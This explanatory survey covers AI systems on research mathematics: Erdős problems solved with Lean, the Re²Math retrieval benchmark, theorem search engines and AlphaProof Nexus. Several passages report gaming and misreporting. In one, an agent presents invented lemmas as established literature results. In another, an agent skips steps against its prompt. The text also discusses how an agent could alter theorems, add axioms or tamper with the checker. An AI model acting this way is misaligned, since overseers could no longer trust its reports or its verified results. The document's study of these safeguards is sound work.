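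GPT-5.2 Pro later found the same family independently, working with Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing Lean proofs. People noticed only afterwards that the problem matched one from China's 2012 team selection test. A commenter on a forum page about the test had called the problem "too easy". The Lean proof is still valid, but the result is not new.

For problem 728, a similar search found nothing. The problem is to determine how large a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, and the AI systems proved that it can be as large as any constant multiple of log n. Sothanaphan (2026) explains the proof and its history in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof that Aristotle had written in Lean from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The website's wording of the problem was vague, and its users decided that this proof answered only part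 of the question. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument, and by 6 January Aristotle had formally proved the version of the problem that the users had agreed on.

The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, which turns the problem into finding m for which C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m). For each prime p, the number of factors of p in C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. The proof then shows that some values of m produce enough carries for every prime at once.

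KoishiChan, a user of the site who had found earlier solutions to several problems that AI had supposedly solved first, looked for an earlier solution to Problem 728 and found none. Sothanaphan therefore describes 728 as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by AI without human help, but notes that an earlier solution may still turn up.

The theorem was newer than the method used to prove it. Carl Pomerance had used the same idea about carries in a 2015 paper on a closely related question. When users of the site asked him about the AI proof, he replied on 11 January that he could probably modify his argument to get a similar result, and he then wrote a note that does so. Barreto, who also co-authored the study of 700 problems, says in it that the AI's argument closely follows earlier human work.

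## Re²Math: finding a published theorem that a proof can use

An agent can correctly quote a theorem from a real paper that doesn't help with the proof, because the theorem's conditions don't hold there or its conclusion is too weak. In *Re²Math*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave seven models a search engine and 200 gaps in published proofs, and asked for a theorem that would close each gap. Grok 4 returned a statement that its source supported for 41.5% of the gaps, but closed only 3.5% of the 200. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, closed 7.0%.

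Search engines that index individual theorems instead of papers find known results more often than Google or a chatbot does. There is still very little evidence that using these search engines increases the number of correct proofs.

### From a citation to a gap

The benchmark, released in May 2026, is built from published papers. A largely automatic process looks for places where the proof of a paper's main theorem relies on an outside result, and creates a gap by cutting the proof off just before the citation. The model receives the paper's definitions and assumptions, the main theorem, and up to five passages of the proof before the cut. The full collection has 860 of these gaps from 631 papers, and the test set has 40 from each of five areas of mathematics.

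The model first describes the kind of result that would continue the proof. It then writes one query for Google Scholar, reads the titles, authors and snippets of the top 20 results, and may open one of them. It then states a theorem from that source. Lyu and colleagues turned off the models' own web search so that all seven used the same search engine. They also excluded anything published after the year of the original paper.

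An answer is correct if its source contains the theorem or supports a faithful restatement of it, and the theorem justifies the next step of the proof. The source doesn't have to be the one that the paper's author cited. The model has to choose from real search results, so it can't invent a paper the way models without search did during Aletheia's development, but it can still misstate what a paper says.

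An eighth language model judged the answers. One person then checked 175 of its verdicts, including all 45 successes, and rejected three of those. These rejections would lower Claude's score to 6.5% and GPT-5.2's from 3.0% to 2.0%. The check was not fully independent, because the person worked from judgments that an assistant had prepared.

### Where the attempts failed

| Model | Described the right kind of result | Search returned the cited source | Source supports the statement | Statement closes the gap |
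|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 10.5% | 24.0% | 7.0% |
| Grok 4 | 26.5% | 4.5% | 41.5% | 3.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.5% | 6.0% | 24.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.5% | 8.5% | 25.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.0% | 5.5% | 29.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0% | 5.5% | 12.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 40.5% | 6.0% | 17.0% | 1.0% |

The models returned a total of 345 statements that their sources supported, and 45 of these, about one in eight, closed the gap. Claude did best at this step, with 14 out of 48, while Grok had 7 out of 83. The ranking is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the final scores overlap, running from 4.2% to 11.4% for Claude and from 1.7% to 7.0% for both Grok and Kimi.

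A model can miss one of the earlier stages and still succeed. In 42 of the 45 successes, the model used a different source from the one the author cited. On one gap about Brownian motion, five models succeeded, although three had not described the right kind of result beforehand.

Some attempts failed at the search. One proof relied on a 1983 theorem by Tulenbaev about Steinberg groups, and six of the seven models put Tulenbaev's name in their query, but none of them found a usable source. Another proof was about cubic threefolds, a kind of geometric space, but the theorem it needed compares two ways of dividing a region into cones. The models searched for the words in the proof, so they got papers about threefolds.

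Lyu and colleagues also tested the models without requiring them to find the paper. For roughly a third of the gaps, they could obtain the text of the cited source and gave it to the models directly. Claude then closed 12.7% of these gaps (9 out of 71), Gemini 7.5% and GPT-5.2 7.0%. The other four models stayed below 3%. These gaps are not a random sample, so the comparison with the ordinary scores is rough, but even a perfect search engine for papers would evidently leave most gaps open. In the ordinary runs, the harness cut the text of each opened paper to a fixed length. If it did the same here, some failures may have occurred because the theorem was missing from the text the models received.

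### The right conclusion with the wrong conditions

One gap comes from a paper about the energy of points on a sphere. In the simplest case, the energy of N unit vectors in d-dimensional space is the sum of (x_i · x_j)² over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself, where x_i · x_j is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The problem is to find how small this sum can be.

The proof uses positive definite functions. A function f is positive definite on the sphere if the sum of c_i c_j f(x_i · x_j) is nonnegative for all unit vectors x_i and numbers c_i. By Schoenberg's theorem, a continuous f has this property exactly when it is a finite or infinite sum of certain Gegenbauer polynomials, each multiplied by a nonnegative number.

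One of these polynomials is t² − 1/d, up to a positive factor. It is positive definite by Schoenberg's theorem, so setting every c_i to 1 shows that the sum of [(x_i · x_j)² − 1/d] over all N² pairs is at least 0. The energy is therefore at least N²/d. Three perpendicular vectors in ordinary space reach this bound, since their energy is 3 and 3²/3 = 3.

For this gap, Schoenberg's paper was among the top 20 search results for all seven models. Qwen opened a related paper and took from it a true theorem that also concludes that a function is positive definite. But that theorem requires the function to be sufficiently smooth and its derivatives to have particular signs, and the proof had not established either condition.

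For example, suppose a theorem covers only functions whose first derivative never changes sign. It would not apply to t² − 1/3, even though that function is positive definite, because the derivative, 2t, is negative for negative t and positive for positive t. Of the seven models, only Claude returned Schoenberg's theorem in a usable form.

A theorem can also have suitable conditions but too weak a conclusion. Another proof needed a theorem that guarantees, in its simplest case, at least a constant times n³ triangles in a network with n vertices. GPT-5.2 found a true theorem with similar assumptions, but its conclusion guarantees only three groups of about log n vertices each, with every vertex joined to all vertices in the other two groups. That gives about (log n)³ triangles. Ignoring constant factors, a network with a million vertices would be guaranteed roughly 2,600 triangles instead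 of 10^18.

### How far to trust the 7%

The low scores come partly from the rules. If the first paper had nothing useful, a mathematician or a modern research agent would open a second one or change the query. The seven models also date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Other features make the task easier than real research. At least six of the 42 successes that passed the human check used a source with the same title as the paper the gap came from. On the Brownian motion gap, for example, all five successful models took their statement from such a source. The search could return these sources because it excluded only papers from later years. The rules allow them if they state or prove the result independently of the passage with the gap. But someone still writing the paper could not have found the theorem there.

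### Searching for theorems instead of papers

Google Scholar returns papers, so a minor lemma on page 30 is hard to find unless the title or abstract hints at it. In *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026) built an index with an entry for each theorem. Almost all of its 9.2 million theorems come from the preprint site arXiv, where authors usually upload the source code of their papers. This code marks where each theorem begins and ends, so a program can extract the theorems.

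A language model, DeepSeek V3, then writes a short description of each theorem in plain English, without symbols. Another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The engine embeds a user's query in the same way and returns the theorems with the closest lists. The descriptions make the right theorem easier to find. With one small embedding model, it was among the top 20 results for 25.2% of test queries when the engine used descriptions, and for 9.0% when it used the original formulas.

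Three mathematicians wrote the 111 test queries by describing theorems they remembered, without looking at the index.

| Search tool | Right theorem ranked first | Right theorem in top 20 | Right paper in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem index | 17.1% | 45.0% | 56.8% |
| Theorem index with a second ranking step | 18.9% | 45.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.1% | 27.0% | not given |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with search | 11.7% | 19.8% | not given |
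| Google, limited to arXiv | not applicable | not applicable | 37.8% |

The index clearly finds more of the theorems within the first 20 results. But it ranks the right one first no more often than Gemini does, or barely more often if the second ranking step is used. The test also favours the index. Alexander and colleagues confirmed that every target theorem was in the index, and they used the queries to choose between versions of their system. They counted a chatbot's answer as a miss if it named the right theorem with the wrong number. Most of the queries came from algebraic geometry and analysis.

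These queries are also easier than the gaps in Re²Math in one important way, because the mathematicians knew which theorem they wanted, while a model with a gap in a proof first has to work out what to look for.

Matlas, the other large engine, covers published work instead of preprints. *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the engine with 8.07 million statements, slightly fewer than it has now. The statements come from papers published between 1826 and 2025 in 180 journals, chosen by how often the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians cite them. Since many of these papers exist only as PDFs, software first converts the pages to text. A language model then identifies how theorems are formatted in each document, and a program uses these patterns to find the theorems.

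Matlas also tries to make each statement understandable by itself. Suppose a paper defines a network as "admissible" if it is connected and every vertex has exactly three neighbours, and later proves a lemma that every admissible network has an even number of vertices. A reader who sees only the lemma can't tell which networks it covers. Matlas records that the lemma depends on the definition and rewrites the lemma to include the missing conditions. It starts with statements that depend on no others and works up from there, so it expands a chain of definitions one step at a time.

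This could help with the step that failed most often in Re²Math, because a model can only check the conditions it is given. A short description is good for finding a theorem, but it may omit the condition that fails. However, Ju, Chen and colleagues publish no retrieval scores for Matlas, so readers cannot compare the two engines or tell how much the unfolding helps.

### From better search to better proofs

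Alexander and colleagues used a single question to test how their index affects a model's reasoning. The question was whether limits of elliptic surfaces, which are made up of a family of curves, always keep this structure. Without the index, Claude Opus 4.5 answered that they do and gave a confident but wrong argument. With the index, it found the relevant theorems and answered correctly that some limits lose the structure, because one curve shrinks to a point and all the others then pass through that point. This shows that retrieval can help, but one question is not enough to estimate how often. The test also compared the index only with no retrieval, not with ordinary web search.

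The evidence for Matlas is also a case study. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave the agent Rethlas an early version of Matlas and an open problem D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. The problem was whether every ring (a system with addition and multiplication) that is "weakly quasi-complete" is also "quasi-complete". Rethlas searched for a ring with certain properties, and Matlas returned a paper from a line of research that looked useful. Rethlas followed that research to a theorem by Jensen, which specifies when a given ring is the completion of another ring with suitable properties. It applied the theorem to power series in x, y and z with x² = yz, and had a counterexample after about 45 minutes.

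Here the agent found a theorem and applied it correctly. A second agent, Archon, later proved the result in Lean, including the key results from Jensen's paper and five other sources, so the power series meet Jensen's conditions.

Ju, Gao and colleagues think Jensen's theorem would be very hard to find without expertise in the area. But they did not run Rethlas on the problem without Matlas, and it might still have found the theorem by searching the web. The comparisons Liu collects don't show whether Matlas was needed, because they test the whole of Rethlas against a model alone.

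*PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test, although it uses general literature search and not a theorem index. The same agent, running on the same model, tried to prove the same 51 published results, mostly about optimization, under three conditions. GPT-6 Astra graded the proofs.

| Access to literature | Complete proofs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 51 | 35.3% |
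| Titles and abstracts of earlier papers | 20 of 51 | 39.2% |
| Live web | 29 of 51 | 56.9% |

Access to abstracts added two complete proofs, which could easily be chance. Access to the live web added nine more, but that gain could come from finding useful theorems or from finding the published proofs themselves, which Miao and colleagues point out may have been online. These results concern whole proofs, unlike GPT-5's gain from web search on IMProofBench.

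The results for abstracts don't rule out a benefit from theorem search, because an abstract rarely gives a theorem's exact hypotheses. A fourth condition could provide the full text of earlier papers, excluding those that contain the answers. A fifth could replace the paper search with a theorem index over the same papers. For search within Lean's library, *LeanSearch v2* (2026) and *Lean Finder V2* (2026) already make this kind of comparison. They change the search engine, keep the rest of the proving setup fixed, and count the finished proofs.

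## AlphaProof Nexus: a proof checker in the loop on open problems

An agent that finds the right theorem can still misapply it, and if the proof is in prose, someone has to read the whole argument to find out. AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2026, writes its proofs in Lean, so the checker catches such mistakes while the agent is still working. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in October, reports that the system settled 9 of 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. The study also compares four versions of the agent, but all four get feedback from Lean, so the comparison can't show how many problems the model would have solved without it.

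### Editing a proof until it compiles

The user gives the agent a Lean file that contains the target theorem and any definitions it needs. The word "sorry" stands in for the missing proof so that the file still compiles. Markers show which parts the agent may change. The agent can add its own lemmas and definitions, but it can't alter the theorem. If the theorem answers a yes-or-no question, the agent also fills in True or False, so it can prove or disprove a conjecture.

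A Lean proof is a series of small steps, and Lean tracks the goals that remain after each one. In an invented example, the agent must prove that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n. It replaces the placeholder with two cases, n even and n odd, and puts a new placeholder in each. The file then compiles with two goals open.

The agent fills the first gap with a library lemma: if a is even, then a × b is even. It then tries the same lemma on the second gap. Lean rejects this edit, and the error message shows that the lemma needs a proof that n is even, while the only fact available is that n is odd. In its next edit, the agent proves that n + 1 is even and applies the version of the lemma for an even second factor. The file now compiles with no placeholders, so the proof is finished.

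Research problems take far more edits, so the agent works in episodes. Within an episode, the model sees Lean's response after every edit. If placeholders remain at the end, the model adds a comment to the file about what it has learned. The next episode starts with only that file, so these comments serve as the agent's memory. A program called SafeVerify checks each file for tampering, and if a file fails, the agent goes back to the previous version.

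### Four versions of the agent

All four agents use the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. They differ in two components, which gives a two-by-two design.

| Agent | AlphaProof as a tool | Shared pool of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| A (basic) | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D (full) | Yes | Yes |

AlphaProof is an older DeepMind system that learned to prove olympiad-level theorems in Lean through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). An agent can send it the remaining gaps in a draft proof. For each gap, AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A disproof is useful because it shows that one of the agent's lemmas is false and that the plan has to change.

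In agents A and B, several copies of the model, called subagents, work on the same problem independently. In C and D, the subagents share a pool of unfinished drafts, and each new episode starts from a draft in the pool. This is a form of evolutionary search, which normally needs a score to decide which candidates to develop. Lean doesn't provide such a score, because a proof is either complete or incomplete. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks drafts in groups of seven by how plausible, clear and novel they are.

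A program turns these rankings into Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players. The agents mostly continue from highly rated drafts, but drafts they have rarely tried get a bonus. A shared record keeps AlphaProof from working twice on a gap that appears in several drafts.

### Erdős problem 125, from a failed lemma to a proof

Problem 125, open since 1996, is about two sets of numbers. Set A contains the numbers whose base 3 digits are all 0 or 1, such as 0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and 10. Set B is defined the same way in base 4 and begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17. A + B is the set of all sums of a number from A and a number from B.

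The question is whether A + B has positive lower density. Positive lower density means that, for all large enough N, the share of numbers below N that belong to A + B stays above some fixed positive value. The lower density is zero if this share gets arbitrarily close to zero at arbitrarily large N.

Tsoukalas and colleagues publish a condensed log of agent D's work on this problem. After five minutes of reasoning, the model concluded that the lower density is zero and set the answer to False. It split the proof into lemmas and called AlphaProof, which ran for ten minutes. AlphaProof proved three easy lemmas about the sizes of the sets but failed on the hard fourth lemma, which restated the theorem itself, that the lower density of A + B is 0.

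The model wrote that this lemma was "too monolithic" and broke it up. One new lemma was that the ratio of some power of 3 to some power of 4 is as close to 1 as desired. Another was that A + B has gaps at the scale of such a pair. Together, these two would imply the failed lemma. After four more edits, the model called AlphaProof again, and AlphaProof proved all six remaining goals within three minutes.

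The powers 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256, which differ by about 5%, show why close powers create gaps in A + B. The largest number in A below 243 is 121, and the largest number in B below 256 is 85. Sums that use only numbers up to these are at most 121 + 85 = 206, and sums that use a larger number from either set are at least 243. A + B therefore contains no number from 207 to 242.

The general proof applies this idea repeatedly. Suppose 3^k and 4^m are both very close to some number M. The last k digits of a number in A contribute at most about M/2, and the last m digits of a number in B contribute at most about M/3. Together they contribute at most about 5M/6, so the sums fall within about the first 5/6 of each stretch of length M. The leading digits also form numbers in A and B, so a stretch contains sums only if its position in the list of stretches is, up to a small error, a number in A + B.

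Going from the numbers below N to the numbers below M × N therefore multiplies the share by roughly 5/6. The written proof uses the weaker factor 0.99, which is enough because repeating the step still brings the share towards zero. Each repetition needs a closer pair of powers 3^k and 4^m, because N multiplies the mismatch between them. Such pairs always exist because the ratio of the logarithms of 4 and 3 is irrational.

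The theorem does not settle whether A + B has positive upper density, because the share could still return to some fixed positive value at other large N.

### The nine Erdős statements

Agent D attempted every Erdős statement in Formal Conjectures, a public Lean collection, using at most 3,000 episodes on each. The developers didn't select the problems, although the collection favours ones that are easy to express in Lean. It also lists parts and variants of a problem separately. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine solved statements belong to seven problems, and they consider four of those clearly resolved.

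| Problem | What the agent settled | Status of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Two of its three parts | Open |
| 26 | A variant posed by Tenenbaum | Resolved |
| 125 | The lower-density question | Resolved |
| 138 | A variant, also posed by Erdős | Open |
| 152 | The whole question | Resolved |
| 741 | Both parts, with one reading of "density" | Marked solved, but another reading is open |
| 846 | The whole question | Resolved |

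Some of the proofs are short. Problem 138 concerns the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N such that every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to N red and blue gives some k evenly spaced numbers the same colour. For example, W(3) is 9. The agent solved a variant that asks whether the difference W(k + 1) − W(k) grows without limit, by proving that the difference is at least k.

The proof starts with a colouring of the numbers up to W(k) − 1 that has no k evenly spaced numbers of one colour. It then adds k more numbers, one at a time. Each new number is red unless that would complete k + 1 evenly spaced red numbers, in which case it is blue. This method fails only if some number x would complete both a red sequence with spacing r and a blue one with spacing b.

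Each of those sequences must already include one of the newly added numbers, so r and b are both less than k. The number x − r × b is then in both sequences, b steps back in the red one and r steps back in the blue one. This is impossible because no number has two colours, so the method never gets stuck. A mathematician can check this argument in a few minutes without Lean, but finding it was the difficult part. The main question of problem 138, whether the k-th root of W(k) grows without limit, is one of the 68 harder problems in FrontierMath Erdős, and none of the models tested there solved it.

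Some of the results were close to existing work. After the developers shared the proofs for problem 12, readers noticed that a small change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would also answer both parts. An internal OpenAI model independently found the solution to problem 846, and commenters on the Erdős website pointed out that the result also follows from an argument by Reiher, Rödl and Sales. As in Aletheia's prose run on Erdős problems, people who knew the literature were needed to establish what was already known.

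The developers also used agent D in ongoing research. In algebraic geometry, it solved two of four open problems, one of which had been open for about 15 years. In optimization, it improved the known guarantee on how fast an algorithm called anchored gradient descent-ascent converges. The researchers had marked the algorithm's step sizes as editable, so the agent searched for good step sizes and a proof at the same time.

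### Conjectures about integer sequences

The other large test used the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database where contributors also record conjectures. Gemini selected 500 of 2,649 open conjectures, leaving out famous ones, and a Gemini-based agent translated them into Lean. A change of Lean version made eight unusable. Agent D proved 44 of the remaining 492, counting only those that people confirmed were correctly translated and previously unproved.

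To catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gives the right first few terms. One of the 44 conjectures is about the number of non-empty subsets of {1, ..., n} whose average is a whole number. For n = 1 to 4 the counts are 1, 2, 5 and 8. A definition that mistakenly included the empty set would give 2, 3, 6 and 9 and fail the test. The test covers only the definition of the sequence, though, so it would not catch a mistake in the claim about the sequence.

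This conjecture gives a detailed approximation for large n that starts with 2^(n+1)/n × (1 + 1/n + 3/n² + 13/n³). Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest that much of the work was guessing the formula, which a person had already done. The agent proved the formula for all n, whereas GPT-5.5 had no such general proof when it worked out its formulas for twisted torus knots.

Newer models do much better on the same conjectures with a simpler agent. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave general-purpose models a command line, a text editor, Lean and SageMath, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus. With a limit of $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random sample of 100.

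Adamczewski concludes that giving a model simple tools may work better than giving it an elaborate procedure. The comparison supports this only weakly, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 came out two to three months after the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus, and the agent that used them also had SageMath. People checked the translations of the 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus proved, but nobody did the same for all 147. Adamczewski thinks some of the 492 are probably misformalized and that these are likely to be easier, though there would have to be a great many of them to explain the whole difference between 44 and 147.

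### What a solution costs

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of computation at a few hundred dollars per solved Erdős problem. The developers told Adamczewski that each solved OEIS conjecture cost roughly $10 on average, and the hardest cost up to about $50.

These figures leave out the 344 of 353 Erdős statements that Agent D failed to solve. If every attempt had cost $300, the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved statement. The true figure may well be higher, since failed runs continue until they reach the limit and so probably cost more than successful ones.

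Counting failed attempts also raises the cost per success for the simpler agent on the OEIS conjectures. Each conjecture that Opus 4.8 settled cost about $10. If its 345 failures each used the full $50, the total is about $127 per settled conjecture. That is still cheap, but more than ten times the figure for successes alone.

### Comparing the four agents

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested all four agents on the nine Erdős statements that D had solved. They ran C and D ten times on each, with ten subagents per run. They ran A and B 100 times with a single subagent, and grouped these runs to simulate subagents working in parallel. They counted a group as successful if any of its runs succeeded, and its cost included the cost of all its runs up to that point.

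The basic agent solved all nine, which the developers had not expected. They chose D for the main run because simple loops did poorly on competition problems when they planned the project. They attribute the basic agent's success to better language models and feedback from Lean.

The main cost comparison covers six of the nine statements. A and B cost about the same on four of these, while B was more efficient on problem 125 and the second part of problem 12. Agent D was two to five times cheaper than A and B on problems 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the other four. D's extra machinery therefore reduced costs on some difficult problems but raised them on easier ones.

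The published costs for B and D leave out AlphaProof's computation, about $60 per problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that adding this cost would change the results for the six statements by no more than the margin of error. It could change the result for the second part of problem 741, where a proof cost less than $25 in language-model computation.

The shared pool of drafts also seems to help only when there are several subagents. A version of D with one subagent did worse than the basic agent, which continues from its own last draft. Versions with three or six were more efficient than the full ten on easier problems, but no better on the hardest. Costs varied a lot between runs, so small differences mean little.

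The basic agent, A, solved all nine statements it was tested on, but these were the nine of 353 that D had already solved. Nobody ran A on the other 344, so the experiment could show A doing as well as D or worse, but not A solving a statement that D had missed. A would have tied with D on this test even if it could also solve five of the other 344.

This selection favours D, which makes A's nine successes more impressive. But A had 100 attempts at each problem, and the researchers already knew that a proof of each could be found. Someone who starts with 353 open problems doesn't know which nine to try 100 times.

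Lean feedback was not enough for weaker models. The basic agent solved none of the nine problems when Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, and giving Gemini 3.0 Flash access to AlphaProof didn't help. AlphaProof alone also solved none, although it had more than twice as much computing time per problem as it typically used inside the larger system.

The experiments did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same budget but without Lean's messages. In such a test, the model could write complete Lean proofs that Lean would check only at the end. This would separate the benefit of feedback during the work from the benefit of many attempts and a reliable final check. Other studies have tested models with and without Lean tools, though mostly on easier problems.

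### What Lean's acceptance guarantees

Lean checks every step of a proof, however long it is, but an agent that can edit files might change the theorem, add a convenient axiom or interfere with the checker. People also need to know that it hasn't done any of these.

Adamczewski and Bloom explain that their own benchmark guards against this by using a separate, clean copy of Lean to check the agent's proof against a trusted copy of the statement. The check accepts only Lean's three standard axioms, so it rejects a leftover placeholder, which Lean treats as an additional axiom. One still has to trust Lean's core program, the comparison program and the isolation between the two environments.

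This trust is reasonable, but the choice of checking program can change a score slightly. Adamczewski checked Opus 4.8's submissions again with a different program. The second program rejected the solutions to five conjectures because their Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that the first had rejected only because it ran out of resources. The total fell from 147 to 144.

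The larger risk is a misformalization, and two arose from the word "density". The developers' Lean versions of problems 125 and 741 at first used natural density, the value that the share of numbers below N that belong to a set approaches as N grows. Many sets have no such value. For example, numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up 11% of the numbers up to 999 and 56% of those up to 1,999. The share keeps swinging between roughly these two values as N grows, so the set has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9 but no natural density.

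The first part of problem 741 is whether every set A for which A + A has positive density can be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. Agent D proved that the answer is no for natural density. Thomas Bloom then observed that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and the agent proved that the answer is yes for that version. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the version with lower density is still open.

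Lean accepted both proofs, and both are correct, but Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the question Erdős meant to ask. After each success, the developers had experts compare the formal statement with the original, which is much less work than reading a long proof line by line. For problem 125, they changed natural density to lower density, and the agent solved the new version too.

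The proofs helped expose the ambiguity, since people reread a question when its answer depends on a technicality. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore also present the agent as a tool for finding misformalizations. But it finds only the ones it can exploit, because a statement that is accidentally harder than the original would look like another unsolved problem.

A problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green had a similar history. It asks whether two classes of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Approximate numerical calculations then pointed to a possible counterexample on a group with three elements. The researchers stated in Lean that this example disproves the conjecture, and the agent produced a proof that Lean verified.

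Lean would have rejected the fundamentally wrong proofs that Aletheia's verifier approved, but it could have accepted the answers that were correct only under an unintended reading of the problem.

### Where the agent got stuck

Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at the highest-rated drafts for a random sample of the Erdős problems that agent D failed to solve. They found two common faults but don't say how often each occurred.

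In the first, the agent put the whole difficulty of the problem into one helper lemma and left a placeholder for its proof. The lemma usually restated the target theorem. Such a draft compiles and may contain many proved lemmas, but it is no closer to a solution. The early draft for problem 125 had this fault too, but the agent went on to find smaller lemmas that AlphaProof could prove. On the unsolved problems, it never got beyond such drafts.

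The agent covered several steps of reasoning with a single placeholder, even though its prompt prohibited this. The model that rated the drafts was also instructed to mark down any that skipped the central idea, yet such drafts still ranked highest. Perhaps none of the alternatives were better. If so, a high rating meant only that a draft was the best of a poor group, and the agents may have worked for many episodes on plans that had no chance of succeeding.

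The second fault resembles the false citations in prose proofs. The agent left a lemma unproved and described it as an established result from the literature. The researchers checked such lemmas by hand and found that the supposed results were invented. Agent D had no literature search. A search tool might have prevented some of these inventions, but access to 476,000 mathematics papers did not raise the models' scores in *OEIS Open*.

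A reader of a prose proof may accept an invented theorem because it sounds familiar, but in Lean the theorem remains a visible gap and the final check rejects the file. The invention can still waste the agent's time. A real theorem that nobody has added to Mathlib is also a gap, so the agent must prove it, which may be harder than the rest of the problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that most successes came in areas where Mathlib is well developed, such as combinatorics and number theory.

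Some of the mathematicians who worked with the system found the unfinished drafts useful. Lean had already checked the completed parts, so the mathematicians could concentrate on the gaps. This account comes from the developers, who didn't measure how much time the drafts saved.

### How other mathematicians judged the results

Johannes Schmitt, the lead author of IMProofBench, described his impression of how other mathematicians had reacted to the solutions in *KI in der Mathematik* (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, 2026), a collection of expert statements for journalists. He isn't a specialist in the areas concerned. By his account, some of the solutions were real progress on small questions that people had tried and failed to answer, while others were partial, or close to existing work that nobody had recognised as a route to a proof.

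Schmitt called the work an interesting data point for May 2026, but much less significant than the proofs OpenAI and Anthropic published later in the year. He praised the developers for releasing both Lean proofs and readable versions written by people, but noted that outsiders can't use the system. Schmitt is not entirely independent of the project. Gergely Bérczi, one of its authors, also worked on IMProofBench, and Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* describes another mathematical agent that he and Schmitt developed together.

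Bloom has long criticised the use of his website's whole list of Erdős problems as a measure of AI progress. In their paper, Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only simple changes to known techniques. They make exceptions for a few famous problems, such as the unit distance conjecture, but AlphaProof Nexus solved none of the exceptions they name.

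The low success rate (nine of 353, or 2.5%) also fits an earlier warning by Terence Tao. He had estimated that AI succeeds on only one or two percent of Erdős problems, mostly the easier ones, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*.

A more enthusiastic commentary in the same issue of *Science* declared that the era of AI for research-level mathematics had arrived, the journalist 张 (2026) reports in *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题*. 张 also reports that some mathematicians worry heavy use of AI could weaken people's motivation to explore problems and understand proofs.

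## Lean agents with tools added and removed

The AlphaProof Nexus comparison did not test agents without Lean's error messages, but several other studies did, on easier tasks. Agents in those studies succeeded less often without the messages. Searching Mathlib made a smaller difference, and often hardly any once an agent had feedback from Lean.

### Eight attempts or eight rounds

*What Helps Agentic Lean Provers?* (Ammanamanchi, 2026) tested Gemini on a fixed set of 100 Lean tasks. Gemini solved none with one attempt per task and three with eight independent attempts. When it had eight rounds to compile a proof, read the errors and revise, it solved between five and eight, depending on the run.

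Comparing eight rounds of feedback with a single attempt mixes the effect of feedback with the effect of extra compute, since eight attempts without feedback already solved three tasks. Comparing eight rounds with eight attempts is fairer, and shows a gain of two to five tasks. The compute still isn't perfectly matched, because in later rounds the model uses extra tokens to read its earlier drafts and Lean's messages.

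Some of this small gain could be luck. If the best run with feedback solved the same three tasks plus five more, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. But all four runs with feedback solved more than three tasks, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

A rough calculation shows why revising a proof can work better than starting again. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 1/2. One complete attempt succeeds with probability 1/1,024, and at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds about 0.8% of the time. If Lean instead identifies the wrong steps and the model retries only those, the chance that all ten are right after eight rounds is (1 − 1/2⁸)¹⁰, or about 96%. Real agents gain far less, because an error message may not show how to fix a step, and sometimes the whole plan is wrong.

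Ammanamanchi also tried giving the agent more information. Showing it the goals that remained unproved had mixed results. Tools for querying the library and retrieving lemmas mostly changed what the agent looked up, which results it cited and which tasks it reached, but did not reliably make it better at proving.

In many of the failed runs, the agent kept looking things up and never turned what it found into a final proof. It may have kept searching when it should have written a draft, or because it had no idea how to prove the theorem. Requiring a full draft after a fixed number of lookups would help to separate these explanations.

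### Feedback, then memory, then search

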